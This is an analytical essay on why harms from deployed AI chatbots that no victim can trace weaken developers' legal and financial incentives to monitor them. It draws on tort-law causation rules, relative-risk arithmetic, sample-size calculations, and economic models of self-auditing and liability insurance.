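# How untraceable harms weaken developers' incentives to monitor deployed models

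## What monitoring a deployed model involves, and how to tell whether a harm can be traced

Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and analysing evidence of how people use a released AI model and what harm it does, and acting on the findings. The organisations that do most of it are the developer, which trains and releases the model, and the deployer, which builds the model into its own service or uses it in its work. Developers also test models before release. But *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, points out that these tests mostly take place in controlled settings, and that a model can respond differently to the same input. Some harms therefore appear only once many people are using the model.

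A harm is untraceable if nobody can show, in individual cases, that a particular model caused it. It may affect many people slightly, or it may look like a misfortune that also happens without the model. The claim is that such harms leave developers with too little reason to monitor. Monitoring costs money, and developers benefit partly by fixing harms before they lead to lawsuits, fines or lost customers. If no victim can prove that the model did the damage, the developer will rarely face these consequences, so it gains little by finding the harm. It may even have a reason not to look, because a company that finds a harm and doesn't fix it has created evidence against itself.

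Work outside AI gives some support to both halves of the claim, that developers have little incentive to look for untraceable harms and a reason not to look. The economics of accident law predicts that parties will tend to invest too little in prevention when a liability rule leaves them without exposure (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites evidence from cyber insurance that companies have buried forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It expects the same in AI, though that is an inference from a neighbouring industry. Developers still have good reason to watch for outages, hackers and conspicuous misuse, because the claim covers only harms that would never be traced to them.

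### The steps of monitoring

Monitoring has four steps: record, analyse, escalate and correct. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) takes this sequence from cybersecurity incident response. A developer continuously gathers data on the model's behaviour and use, searches it for anomalies, and passes worrying cases to people with the authority to act. Those people can block particular users, limit the model's hourly outputs, filter its outputs, remove a feature, forbid some uses, or shut the model down. Afterwards the developer repairs the model and uses the lessons to update its threat planning.

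Each correction carries reputational, financial and legal risks for the developer, according to O'Brien and colleagues, who add that a company that withdraws a model as a precaution may lose ground to a competitor that does not. The last step also depends on how much control the developer has over the model. A developer that serves its model through its own interface can restrict it quickly. One that has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) mostly cannot, because anyone can then copy and run them.

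To illustrate these steps, O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises the hourly limit on requests to its model. Users build autonomous agents with the model, and some of the agents run a destabilisation campaign against a small country's government. The company learns of this from investigative journalists, holds an emergency meeting and restores the limit for all but a few safety-critical customers. This harm is large and visible enough for journalists to find. If the harm were a small rise in a common illness, they would have nothing to investigate, and the developer would have to detect it through its own analysis.

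Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, which cover whether a system works as intended, runs without interruption, serves its human users well, resists attack, complies with the rules, and benefits people at large. To keep the scope manageable, their definition includes measurements of the AI system and the components around it but excludes measurements of society, so a developer could do a great deal of monitoring in this sense without counting the people injured.

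Even monitoring aimed at injury usually counts something else. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) includes a case study of chatbots and self-harm that would count the conversations per year in which a US user seeks support over suicidal thoughts and the system encourages the thoughts or fails to discourage them. That count would be useful, but it measures bad responses, and nobody knows how many deaths a thousand bad responses cause. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which tests software for spotting psychologically risky replies, states that its detectors find patterns in the model's behaviour and that only a separate study following users over time could establish which patterns lead to harm.

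### Who holds which data

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) divides the relevant information into three kinds: which products and industries have adopted a model, how people use those products, and what incidents and wider effects follow. Different parties hold each kind. When someone practises French with Duolingo Max, for instance, Duolingo receives the usage data as the deployer, and the company hosting the underlying model, GPT-4, also processes it. Users and deployers often expect the host not to read this data, although a host may still analyse it anonymously for safety. If people run a model with published weights on their own machines, no central party sees the usage.

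| Party | What it usually holds | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Usage logs from its own service; the history of model versions; its test results | Diagnoses and deaths; data on people who do not use the model; use of published weights |
| Deployer | Logs from its own application; customer details; complaints | Details of the model's training and updates; cases at other deployers |
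| User | Their own injury; their own conversations, if the service keeps them | Other people's cases; proof of which model version answered |
| Hospital | Diagnoses, treatments and deaths | Whether a patient used a model, and which one |
| Regulator | Reports that others send in; in some fields, the power to demand more | Usage logs, unless a law or an agreement supplies them |

To find out whether a model makes people ill, someone must link the developer's or deployer's usage records to the hospital's illness records, and no party in the table holds both kinds.

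### What a victim has to prove

Shavell's (2008) dictionary entry *liability for accidents* defines two basic rules for when the party that causes an accident pays for it. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm it caused however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the standard a court sets. Negligence is the usual rule, and courts keep strict liability mainly for unusually dangerous activities such as using explosives. In the simplest economic model, either rule leads an injurer to take the right amount of care, because taking less would cost it more in expected damages than it would save.

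Both rules also require the injurer to pay only for losses it caused. In Shavell's example, a firm that has polluted a district is liable for the cancers its pollution caused, but not for those caused by other carcinogens. If nobody can tell the two groups apart, the firm may pay for neither. Replacing negligence with strict liability would spare victims from having to prove that the firm was careless, but they would still have to prove causation.

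Someone suing a developer for negligence must also show that proper care would have prevented the injury, which means tracing the harm past the model to something the developer did or failed to do. Ben-Shahar (1997), in *Causation and Forseeability*, retells an illustration by the legal scholar Kahan. A stadium needs a ten-foot fence, but its owner builds a nine-foot one. The owner is liable for balls that cross between nine and ten feet, but not for higher ones, which would have cleared a proper fence too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that this tracing is hard when information about a company's risk management is not public and when developers, application builders, deployers and users share the responsibility. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) gives the case of a health chatbot that answers a neutral question with dangerous medical misinformation.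 The harm may have been plainly foreseeable, but the user cannot connect it to any particular setting or decision because the company holds the evidence.

In a civil case, the plaintiff, the person who sues, has to prove that their claim is "more likely than not" to be true, meaning a probability above 50%. Where a product may have caused an illness, the plaintiff has to prove both general causation, that the product can cause that kind of illness, and specific causation, that it caused this plaintiff's illness. Studies of groups can settle general causation, but *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a handbook chapter for US judges, stresses that scientists who study groups do not investigate what happened to any one member. Courts have had to work out for themselves how to apply evidence about groups to an individual.

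European Union lawmakers have explicitly acknowledged that people harmed by AI start at a disadvantage when they try to trace the harm. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) finds this acknowledgement in the revised Product Liability Directive and in a proposed AI Liability Directive that the Union never adopted.

### Three ways in which a harm becomes untraceable

**Victims do not notice some harms.** Suppose a recruiter uses a model to screen CVs and the model marks applicants down because of their names, a risk that Stein and colleagues mention. A rejected applicant sees only an ordinary rejection. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, describes users whose grip on reality or ties to other people weaken over months of conversation with an agreeable assistant. Each exchange looks harmless to the user, but the developer can detect the drift by analysing the combined data.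 Lange concludes that the developer owes its users a duty to know. His argument is moral and rests on an analogy with trustees and advisers, and he concedes that the duty requires the developer to watch its users more closely. Such harms undermine liability because it relies on victims to notice an injury and complain.

**The harm has many possible causes.** A teenager who uses a companion chatbot might become depressed. The chatbot may have contributed, but so may school, family, illness or social media, and the depression may have come first and led the teenager to use the chatbot. The victim knows about the harm and may well suspect the model, but it is hard to prove that the model caused it. For example, news reports have linked conversations on the companion service Character.AI to a death, but *CENTRY* (2026) notes that the reports do not establish causation.

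Sometimes nobody can show which model was involved in a harm. For example, someone might follow bad medical advice from an app whose maker buys answers from an outside provider. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how such a provider could advertise one model and serve another, perhaps a smaller or compressed version that costs less to run. The customer would struggle to find out. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) explains that users and outside auditors typically see only the public interface and have no control over the provider's internal logging. Text that circulates online is even harder to trace, since a reader who acts on false health advice may not know that a machine wrote it. Researchers are trying to embed identifying patterns in a model's output, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026)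 still lists using these patterns to assign responsibility as an unsolved problem.

A rule-maker can test whether a harm is traceable by imagining a typical victim and asking three questions. Would this person learn of the injury and consider a model as a possible cause? Could the evidence in the case show that a model more likely than not caused it? Would a surviving record identify the model? If the answer to any of these is no, the harm is untraceable, and removing one obstacle does not remove the others. For example, a perfect log of every conversation would identify the chatbot that the depressed teenager used, but it would not rule out the other explanations for the harm.

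### Ten million users and a common harm

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, and a common harm with many causes, such as a serious depressive episode, affects 1 in 1,000 people a year without any chatbot. At this background rate, there would be 10,000 cases a year among the users. If the model raises each user's risk by 10%, there would be 11,000 cases, and the model would be responsible for the extra 1,000.

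The attributable share is the fraction of cases among exposed people that the product caused. In the example it is 1,000 ÷ 11,000, or 9.1%. It also follows from the relative risk (RR), the rate among exposed people divided by the rate among everyone else:

attributable share = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

With a relative risk of 1.1, the formula gives 0.1 ÷ 1.1, again 9.1%. The share exceeds 50% only when the relative risk exceeds 2, meaning that the product more than doubles the risk. According to Green and colleagues, some US courts use this threshold as a test, letting a jury find specific causation on group evidence alone if the relative risk exceeds 2.0. Other courts treat the figure as one piece of evidence among several. The position in the United Kingdom is looser. Laleng and Feeny (2021), in *Law and Epidemiological Evidence*, report that the Supreme Court judges who discussed a "doubles-the-risk"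 test in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* disagreed about it and did not rule it out.

Under such a test, all 11,000 users in the example lose if they rely on statistics alone. For each of them the probability that the model was to blame is 9.1%. The court is right about 10,000 of them and wrong about 1,000, and it has no means of telling which. Nor do the errors even out over time. Because the share stays below the threshold year after year, the developer pays nothing however many cases come to court. Ben-Shahar relays the economists' name for this pattern, "recurring misses", and their conclusion that a party in this position has no incentive to take care. (Proportional liability, under which the developer would pay 9.1% of every victim's loss, would remove the miss.)

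A signature harm is one so rare otherwise that each case is strong evidence of its cause. Suppose the same chatbot invents a recipe that causes a distinctive kind of poisoning, which normally affects one person a year among 10 million. If the recipe poisons 1,000 users, the attributable share is 1,000 ÷ 1,001, or 99.9%. As many people are hurt as before, but nearly all of them could now win a lawsuit. A handful of cases in one hospital might be enough to reveal the problem.

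Even a harm strongly tied to one cause can be traced only if someone recognises it. Mesothelioma, a rare cancer, is strongly tied to asbestos, but Green and colleagues recount that doctors unfamiliar with the disease entered other causes on death certificates, which delayed the discovery of the link.

Plaintiffs with a common harm can improve on 9.1%, for example by ruling out competing causes. Green and colleagues describe a disease in which genetics accounts for half of the background cases. A plaintiff who can exclude the genetic cause only needs a relative risk above 1.5. At a relative risk of 1.1, the plaintiff would have to exclude causes that account for more than 90% of background cases, which nobody can do with depression.

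Records of what the model wrote can help more. If a transcript shows a chatbot urging a user towards self-harm in the days before an injury, the case no longer depends on statistics, and a court could find causation regardless of the average. Some of the 1,000 may have such a transcript, but not those whom the model harmed through hundreds of bland, agreeable replies.

The average may also mislead, because a relative risk of 1.1 across all users is compatible with a much larger effect on a few of them. Suppose the entire excess falls on 5% of users, 500,000 people who share some vulnerability, and assume for simplicity that their background rate is the same as other users'. They would suffer 500 cases without the model and another 1,000 because of it, so their risk would triple and their attributable share would be 67%. Each of them would then pass the doubling test, provided that somebody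 had identified the group.

| 1,000 extra victims a year | Cases without the model | Attributable share | Claim on statistics alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common harm, spread over 10 million users | 10,000 | 9.1% | Fails |
| Common harm, concentrated in 500,000 users | 500 | 67% | Can succeed |
| Signature harm | 1 | 99.9% | Can succeed |

Traceability therefore depends partly on what people have tried to find out. The developer is best placed to identify the vulnerable 5%, because it can see how each person uses the model. But identifying them would make 1,500 losing claims against it winnable, which gives it a clear reason not to look. Those claims cover the 1,000 cases that the model caused and the group's 500 background cases, which nobody could tell apart from them.

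All these figures depend on assumptions that Green and colleagues identify. The studies must be sound, and the plaintiff must resemble the people in them. The product must also create new cases, not merely bring forward illnesses that would have come later. If it brings illnesses forward, the relative risk understates how many people the product has affected.

### Who could detect the extra cases

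Before anyone can argue about individual victims, somebody has to discover that the rate has risen. The direct way is to compare a group of users with a group of non-users. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group, where p₀ is the rate among non-users and p₁ the rate among users:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, which has a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm when no difference exists. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference. With p₀ = 0.001 and p₁ = 0.0011, the required sample is about 1.6 million people per group. That would give roughly 1,650 expected cases among the non-users and 1,810 among the users. The gap of about 165 is well above the 60 or so by which chance would typically move it.

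A developer with 10 million users has six times as many people as the first group. A plaintiff has one case, and a law firm might gather a few hundred. Independent researchers have samples between these sizes. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared people who used AI companions with three control groups drawn from the discussion site Reddit, each of between 10,000 and 13,400 people. The study covered tens of millions of posts, and groups of this size can reveal shifts in how people write about their state of mind. But for a harm with a background rate of 1 in 1,000, two groups of 13,000 would reliably reveal only a rise to at least about 2.4 times the normal rate. Effects that outsiders could detect this way would therefore tend to be large enough to pass the doubling test.

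Detecting a tripled risk in the vulnerable subgroup takes only about 7,800 people per group. An outside team could run a study of that size if it knew whom to include.

The developer has data on many users, but it usually can't compare their outcomes with those of non-users. It can see that a user has stopped logging in, but not whether the reason is boredom, a hospital admission or a death, and it has no data on non-users. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) liken research on platform data to a study of smoking that looks only at people who buy cigarettes (*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*).

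Finding non-users elsewhere is complicated because many people who avoid one company's chatbot will be using another's. In a US survey cited in the same article, 57% of adults used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. If 57% of the comparison group used rival products with the same effect, the gap between the groups would shrink by more than half, and the required size would grow from 1.6 million to about 9 million per group.

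Making the comparison fair is harder than making the sample large enough. Parikh and colleagues sketch a study of chatbot use and new depression that would follow 13- to 17-year-olds for 12 months, using app-usage logs and a standard questionnaire. They foresee difficulties, including that teenagers prone to depression may seek out chatbots and that the chatbot itself will change between measurements. The first difficulty could also invalidate the comparison in the example of the 10 million users. If people who choose the chatbot already have a 10% higher risk than people who don't, the comparison will show a relative risk of 1.1 even if the model harms nobody, and a larger sample will only make the false result look more certain. Researchers can adjust for the differences they know about, but when the effect is this small, a small unknown difference is enough to mislead them. Green and colleagues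 note that some epidemiologists hesitate to treat even much larger relative risks as evidence of a cause.

Unlike outsiders, a developer can release a new version to a random half of its users and keep the rest on the old one, creating two similar groups of five million each. Comparing them would show whether the new version does more harm than the old one, but not whether the chatbot does more harm than no chatbot. The developer would still need to find out who fell ill, through a survey or health records that users agreed to share.

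A developer that has found no sign of the extra 1,000 cases may not have wanted to find them, or may have lacked the hospital data and comparison group needed to detect them. A penalty for failing to look addresses the first situation but does little about the second, where the developer needs access to health data.

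## Calculating what monitoring is worth to a developer

A developer deciding whether to search for a harm can compare its expected payments with and without the search. These payments include the search itself, any repairs, and any resulting damages and fines. The comparison for society is the same, except that it counts the harm instead of the damages. In the economic models, whether the two comparisons give the same answer depends mostly on whether searching makes the developer easier to sue.

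### When looking does not change the chance of being sued

Strict liability makes an injurer's costs equal to society's. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives the example of an accident that would cause losses of 100 and has a 15% chance of happening if the injurer takes no care. Moderate care costs 3 and cuts the chance to 10%, while high care costs 6 and cuts it to 8%. Adding the cost of care to the expected losses gives totals of 15, 13 and 14, so moderate care is best. An injurer that pays for every loss it causes faces the same totals and chooses moderate care, while one that never pays takes no care.

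Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, extended this reasoning from taking care to learning about risk. In his model, as summarised by Goeschl and Pfrommer (2015) in *Learning by Negligence*, a potential injurer does not know whether its activity is dangerous but can find out at a fixed cost, for example through laboratory tests. Under strict liability, it obtains the information exactly when the benefit to society justifies the cost, because it would bear any losses caused by its ignorance.

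Under negligence, an injurer's incentive to learn about risk depends on the standard the court applies. The incentive is right if the court asks what care the injurer would have taken had it learned what it should have, or if the court can hold it liable for failing to learn as well as for failing to take care. The incentive is too weak if the court asks only whether the injurer was careful given what it knew, since the injurer could then lower the standard by staying ignorant. A court would make this mistake if it examined only how a developer responded to the complaints it had received.

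The incentive is also wrong if the court demands the care that suits the true risk, whether or not the injurer had good reason to discover that risk. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) reports a result by Kaplow and Shavell for a similar rule that suggests why. Under that rule, an injurer that meets the standard escapes liability altogether, so information is worth more to the injurer than to society, and the injurer acquires too much of it.

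Shavell's injurer can find out whether an activity is dangerous before anyone is hurt. Goeschl and Pfrommer consider technologies whose risks become clear only through wide use. They assume that once enough people use the technology, everyone learns whether it is dangerous, because victims, scientists and regulators can all see whether harm occurs. Early use is therefore valuable for what it reveals, and a negligence rule can sometimes do better than strict liability, under which too few people might use the technology for anyone to learn. When harms are untraceable, wide use no longer reveals the danger. Ten million people could use a chatbot for years without anyone discovering that it raises their risk of depression by 10%.

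### When looking makes the developer easier to catch

Shavell's result for strict liability requires that the injurer be just as likely to pay whether or not it has looked for risks. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, drop this assumption. They study companies that check their own compliance with environmental law. These checks produce documents that an inspector can find and inform employees who can blow the whistle. The Coors Brewing Company, for instance, discovered in a costly internal review that beer spilled during manufacturing was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. Colorado's health department then sought more than $1 million in fines based on the company's own disclosure. According to Pfaff and Sanchirico, the department would never have known about the violations otherwise.

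Their model uses six quantities:

- *i* is the cost of investigating.
- *h* is the size of the harm in dollars.
- *c* is the cost of repairing the fault and so preventing the harm.
- *F* is the fine, which here stands for everything the firm pays if caught, including damages.
- *p* is the probability of being caught if the firm has investigated.
- *q* is the probability of being caught if it has not, which is lower than *p*.

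In this economic model, an investigation always reveals the harm, a repair removes it completely, and the firm cares only about its own costs. The model leaves out commercial reasons to monitor, such as keeping customers.

The problem is easiest to solve by starting with the last decision, which is whether to repair a harm the firm has found. The firm can repair it for *c* or leave it and face an expected fine of *pF*, so it will repair if *c* is less than *pF*. Repair is worthwhile for society if *c* is less than the harm, *h*. The firm will therefore repair in exactly the cases where society benefits if *pF* = *h*. If regulators catch half of the firms that have investigated, the fine must be twice the harm.

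Now consider whether to investigate. Society benefits only through the harms worth repairing, each of which saves *h* − *c*. It should therefore want an investigation if:

*i* < expected value of (*h* − *c*) over harms worth repairing

The firm will investigate only if:

*i* + expected value of (*p* − *q*)*F* over harms not worth repairing < expected value of (*qF* − *c*) over harms worth repairing

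The extra term on the left is the firm's risk of being fined for harms that it finds and rightly leaves unrepaired. This term is absent from the calculation of social value because a fine only moves money from one party to another. On the right, *qF* replaces *h*. A firm that hasn't monitored its model expects to pay only *qF* for a harm, which is less than *h*, so it undervalues the chance to make repairs. Both differences lead the firm to monitor too little.

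### A worked example

Suppose a developer suspects that its companion chatbot is harming some users, and an investigation would cost $5 million. There is a 20% chance of a $100 million harm that retraining could prevent for $30 million. There is also a 20% chance of a $50 million harm that the developer could prevent only by removing a popular feature, which would cost $80 million. Otherwise the chatbot is harmless. The probability of being caught is 0.5 if the developer investigates and 0.1 if it doesn't, and the fine is twice the harm.

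| $ million | Society, not looking | Society, looking | Developer, not looking | Developer, looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100m harm, $30m repair (20% chance) | 100 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| $50m harm, $80m repair (20% chance) | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| No harm (60% chance) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of investigating | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Expected total | 30 | 21 | 6 | 21 |

Investigating has the same expected cost, $21 million, for society and for the developer. Not investigating has an expected cost of $30 million for society but only $6 million for the developer. Investigating therefore saves society an expected $9 million, but costs the developer an expected $15 million more than not investigating.

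Of the $24 million gap between these figures, $8 million comes from the fear of fines. There is a 20% chance that the $50 million harm exists, and if it does, investigating raises the expected fine for it from $10 million to $50 million. The other $16 million comes from the developer undervaluing the repair. Spending $30 million to prevent the $100 million harm would leave society $70 million better off, but it would save the developer only $20 million in expected fines. Weighted by the 20% chance, that is a gain of $14 million for society and a loss of $2 million for the developer.

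A fine of ten times the harm would make looking profitable for the developer, but would also lead it to make an unnecessary repair. A developer that didn't look would expect to pay $30 million, exactly what its ignorance costs society. But one that looked and found the $50 million harm would face an expected fine of $250 million, so it would spend $80 million removing the feature to prevent $50 million of harm. That repair would reduce society's gain from $9 million to $3 million. Pfaff and Sanchirico conclude that no single fine based only on the harm can lead firms to make the right decisions about both investigating and repairing. The fine would have to depend on whether the firm has investigated, or on some visible sign that it has.

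A negligence rule solves half of the problem. If the rule works perfectly, a developer owes nothing for harms that were not worth preventing, so it no longer has to fear finding the $50 million harm. But investigating would still cost it $11 million, $7 million more than not investigating, because a developer that stays ignorant of the $100 million harm will probably avoid liability for it.

The example probably understates how much the fear of fines discourages monitoring, because Pfaff and Sanchirico assume that a repair leaves no harm behind. A developer that monitors a released model will often find a harm after it has hurt people, and a repair protects only future users. Suppose that by the time the developer discovers the $100 million harm, the fault has already done another $20 million of damage. Monitoring would raise the expected fine for that damage from $4 million to $20 million,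 and no change to the model would reduce that fine.

### When the developer's own records are the only proof

When fines are set so that *pF* = *h*, a developer that doesn't look pays the fraction *q* ÷ *p* of what its ignorance costs society. In the example, this fraction is 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or one-fifth. Looking costs $21 million, which is 70% of the $30 million that ignorance costs society, so the developer would save money by looking only if the fraction were above 70%. The incentive to look therefore depends on how much harder it is to catch a developer that has kept itself ignorant.

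The incentive to monitor is weakest when nobody can prove the harm without the developer's own records. Then *q* is zero, and a developer that doesn't monitor pays nothing for the harm.

| Situation | Developer's cost of looking | Developer's cost of not looking | Net value of looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking does not affect detection (*p* = *q*) | $21m | $30m | +$9m |
| *p* = 0.5, *q* = 0.1 | $21m | $6m | −$15m |
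| The same, under negligence | $11m | $4m | −$7m |
| Its own records are the only proof (*p* = 0.5, *q* = 0) | $21m | $0 | −$21m |
| No proof even with its records (*p* = *q* = 0) | $5m | $0 | −$5m |

If *p* and *q* are both near zero, no realistic fine can make *pF* equal to *h*. Looking then brings no legal penalty or reward, so the developer loses only the $5 million it spends on the search, rather than $21 million. But a developer that looked would also have no legal reason to repair what it found, so it could discover the $100 million harm and save $30 million by not repairing it.

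Untraceable harms can fall into either of the last two rows. If a chatbot slightly raises every user's risk of depression, each victim's attributable share is only 9.1% even after a perfect internal study, so *p* stays near zero. If the harm falls on a vulnerable 5% of users whom only the developer can identify, *q* is near zero but *p* is not. At $100,000 in damages per case, identifying the group could cost the developer $150 million, including $50 million for background cases.

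A developer may not know in advance which of these situations it is in. A study meant to show that the effect is small and evenly spread might find the vulnerable group instead, and a cautious legal department would consider that risk before approving the study.

### Wagner's argument about toxic products

Chemical manufacturers faced this problem before AI developers did. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argues that US courts give manufacturers "immunity for ignorance" and impose a "penalty for knowledge". A plaintiff with cancer must produce research showing that the product can cause that kind of illness. The manufacturer is best placed to do this research, and if it doesn't, probably nobody else will, which leaves the plaintiff without a case. If the manufacturer does the research and finds a danger, plaintiffs can use the findings as the evidence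 they need to sue.

Wagner distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty that courts tend not to separate. Experiments can't answer some questions, for example because it would be unethical to test a suspected poison on people. Other questions remain open only because nobody has paid for the research, and Wagner calls this uncertainty preventable. Courts make plaintiffs bear both kinds. A chatbot case could also involve both, since it may be impossible to know what caused one teenager's depression but possible to measure the rate of depression among users.

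Wagner criticises Shavell's 1992 article for assuming that plaintiffs can get their evidence elsewhere. In Pfaff and Sanchirico's terms, she argues that *q* is close to zero for most toxic products, except in cases of signature harms and injuries that appear immediately after exposure.

Her objection also bears on proportional liability, because a court can't make the developer pay for the attributable share of harm until someone has established that share. Wagner warns that proportional liability might even strengthen the incentive not to test, because only firms that had done no testing would be sure of escaping it.

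Wagner reports that more than 80% of chemicals on the market had no toxicity research available, and she treats this as evidence that manufacturers choose ignorance. The government wasn't filling the gap. By one count, it had run animal cancer studies on 308 of the 594 substances its agencies had nominated. These figures fit her argument, but they don't show how much of the ignorance was due to liability. Testing is expensive, and many manufacturers might have skipped it even if no court could have used the results. Wagner herself holds the liability rules only partly responsible, alongside market and regulatory failures.

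### Open weights and the limits of strict liability

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan applies the argument to companies that develop general-purpose AI models. Bad publicity already gives them some reason not to investigate dangers, and he argues that the prospect of lawsuits gives them another. A record of careful investigation can help a developer show that it took reasonable care, but it can also help plaintiffs prove causation and show that the developer knew of the danger.

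He expects the problem to be worse for AI than for many other products, because regulators can also demand tests, disclosures or recalls from carmakers and chemical companies, while AI developers face no comparable oversight. He cites recent laws in California and New York that require developers of the most advanced models to adopt safety protocols. But those laws concern catastrophic dangers, such as a model carrying out a cyberattack on its own, and give developers little reason to look for a small rise in depression.

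A developer can also reduce the evidence against it by publishing a model's weights, because people who run the model themselves leave no logs with the developer. Ramakrishnan describes a criminal who uses an openly released model for a cyberattack. The victims must prove causation but will often struggle to show which model the attacker used, which gives the developer an incentive to choose the riskier form of release.

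In the worked example, a developer expects to pay $6 million if it runs its own service without monitoring. It would expect to pay nothing if publishing the weights removed every trace of which model had caused the harm. However, developers have many other reasons to publish weights, and some harms would remain traceable because users keep their conversations. Ramakrishnan identifies an incentive but offers no evidence that any company has acted on it.

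A natural response is to adopt strict liability, so that evidence of carelessness no longer matters. Ramakrishnan gives several reasons why this would be at most a partial cure:

- Evidence that a developer knew about a danger would still expose it to punitive damages, which courts award to punish outrageous conduct on top of compensating the victim. Juries would probably also award more for pain and suffering.
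- Legislators could abolish these awards, but at a heavy cost, because compensation alone can leave companies with too little reason to take care.
- Under strict liability, proof that the product caused the harm may be enough for a plaintiff to win. Creating such proof is therefore even more dangerous for the developer than under negligence, where the plaintiff must also show carelessness.
- Under negligence, a developer that publishes weights without adequate reason risks a finding that the release itself was careless. Strict liability removes this counterweight.

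The numerical example supports Ramakrishnan's preference for negligence, which reduced the developer's loss from investigating to $7 million, down from $15 million. But investigating still left the developer worse off, and he concludes that any form of compensatory liability will tend to discourage it. He therefore wants the law to require developers to investigate, and independent parties to have the power to check that they do.

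### Fines set by a regulator

A regulator that imposes fines after release can run into the same difficulty. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that can investigate a product before release, but only by diverting resources from development. A regulator can investigate after release, fine the firm if it has proof of harm, and sometimes ban the product without proof. In this model, the firm does no investigating if the regulator's actions are efficient once the product is on sale.

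If the expected harm is moderate, the regulator will allow a product whose harm is unknown, so a firm that proves harm only gets itself fined. If the expected harm is large, the regulator will ban the product unless someone establishes how harmful it is. The firm could avoid the ban by investigating, but the efficient fine would then take all its profit. To get the firm to investigate, the regulator has to do something that is inefficient once the harm is known, such as limiting the fine for a very harmful product.

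Figueroa and colleagues focus on products that are hard to modify after a danger is discovered, such as asbestos. A developer that runs its model as a service can often repair it, so learning about a danger has a value that their analysis leaves out. Their result applies better to models with published weights.

They also find that competition leads each firm to investigate less, because a firm that diverts resources to investigation is more likely to lose the race for the market. Several firms that each investigate a little can still do more in total than a monopolist would. This helps only if people can use one firm's findings to learn about the harms of the others' products.

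### How well the assumptions hold

The calculations above assume that the fine depends only on the harm. Suppose instead that a court would add punitive damages, doubling the fine for a developer that knew about a harm and did not fix it. A developer that found the $50 million harm would then face an expected fine of $100 million if it kept the popular feature, so it would spend $80 million to remove it. Its cost of looking would rise from $21 million to $27 million, while its cost of not looking would stay at $6 million. Punitive damages would therefore discourage the developer from looking. If it looked anyway and found the harm, they would lead it to spend more on removing the feature than the harm would have cost.

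This assumes the court punishes a decision that was reasonable given the figures. A well-informed court might accept that an $80 million repair was too expensive for a $50 million harm. But the developer could not be sure of persuading a jury of this when its own memo about the injuries was in evidence.

Diligence can, however, be a defence. Ramakrishnan notes that when OpenAI was sued over a suicide in *Raine v. OpenAI*, it answered the complaint by citing "thorough safety testing before and after releasing each model". Such a defence gives a developer a reason to monitor and to keep records of it, but the strength of that reason depends on how reliably the defence works. Wagner observes that only some US courts accept state-of-the-art research as a complete defence for makers of toxic products. Plaintiffs usually choose where to sue, and a jury may decide that an extensive testing programme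 still fell slightly short.

Even a perfectly reliable defence for diligent developers wouldn't fully solve the problem. It would work like the negligence rule in the example, and the developer would still lose $7 million by monitoring. The defence only helps a developer that gets sued, and a developer that hasn't looked for an untraceable harm may never be sued.

Courts might also make causation easier to prove. Ramakrishnan points out that US judges have often done so where the ordinary rules would shut out a class of plausible claims, such as those of workers exposed to asbestos. In failure-to-warn cases, courts can presume that the victim would have heeded a proper warning. Judge Guido Calabresi went further in *Zuchowicz v. United States*, reasoning that if an act was negligent because it raised the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that accident happened, a jury may find that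 the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan expects judges to want similar rules when, for example, a child with an existing mental illness dies by suicide after talking to a chatbot.

A more generous rule of this kind could improve the incentive considerably. If it raised *q* from 10% to more than 35% and left *p* at 50%, the developer in the example would find monitoring worthwhile. But judges tend to relax the proof of causation when they have strong evidence that the defendant was careless, and in an AI case much of that evidence will come from the developer's files. A rule that depends on those files raises *p* as well as *q*. The rule would improve the incentive more if courts treated the failure to monitor as the careless act, because ignorance would then count against the developer.

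Relaxed rules also help only people who sue, so they do nothing for an applicant who doesn't suspect that a hiring model wrongly rejected them. When a harm has many causes, relaxed rules can make the developer pay far too much. If all 11,000 chatbot users with depression could recover in full, the developer would pay for eleven times as many cases as its model caused. It might then withdraw a useful product instead of studying it.

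Liability insurance can further weaken the incentive to monitor. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that an insured company may prefer not to know whether its product is dangerous, even if finding out is free. A company that doesn't know can buy insurance at a price based on the average risk. A company that finds out must pay a price based on its own risk, which might be much higher. A company that dislikes risk may therefore choose not to find out, even though knowing would help it choose better precautions. Bajtelsmit and Thistle note that insurers usually renew policies every year and can charge more after a bad record of claims, which restores some of the incentive. Untraceable harms don't have this effect because they don't lead to claims.

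### Firms that test in secret

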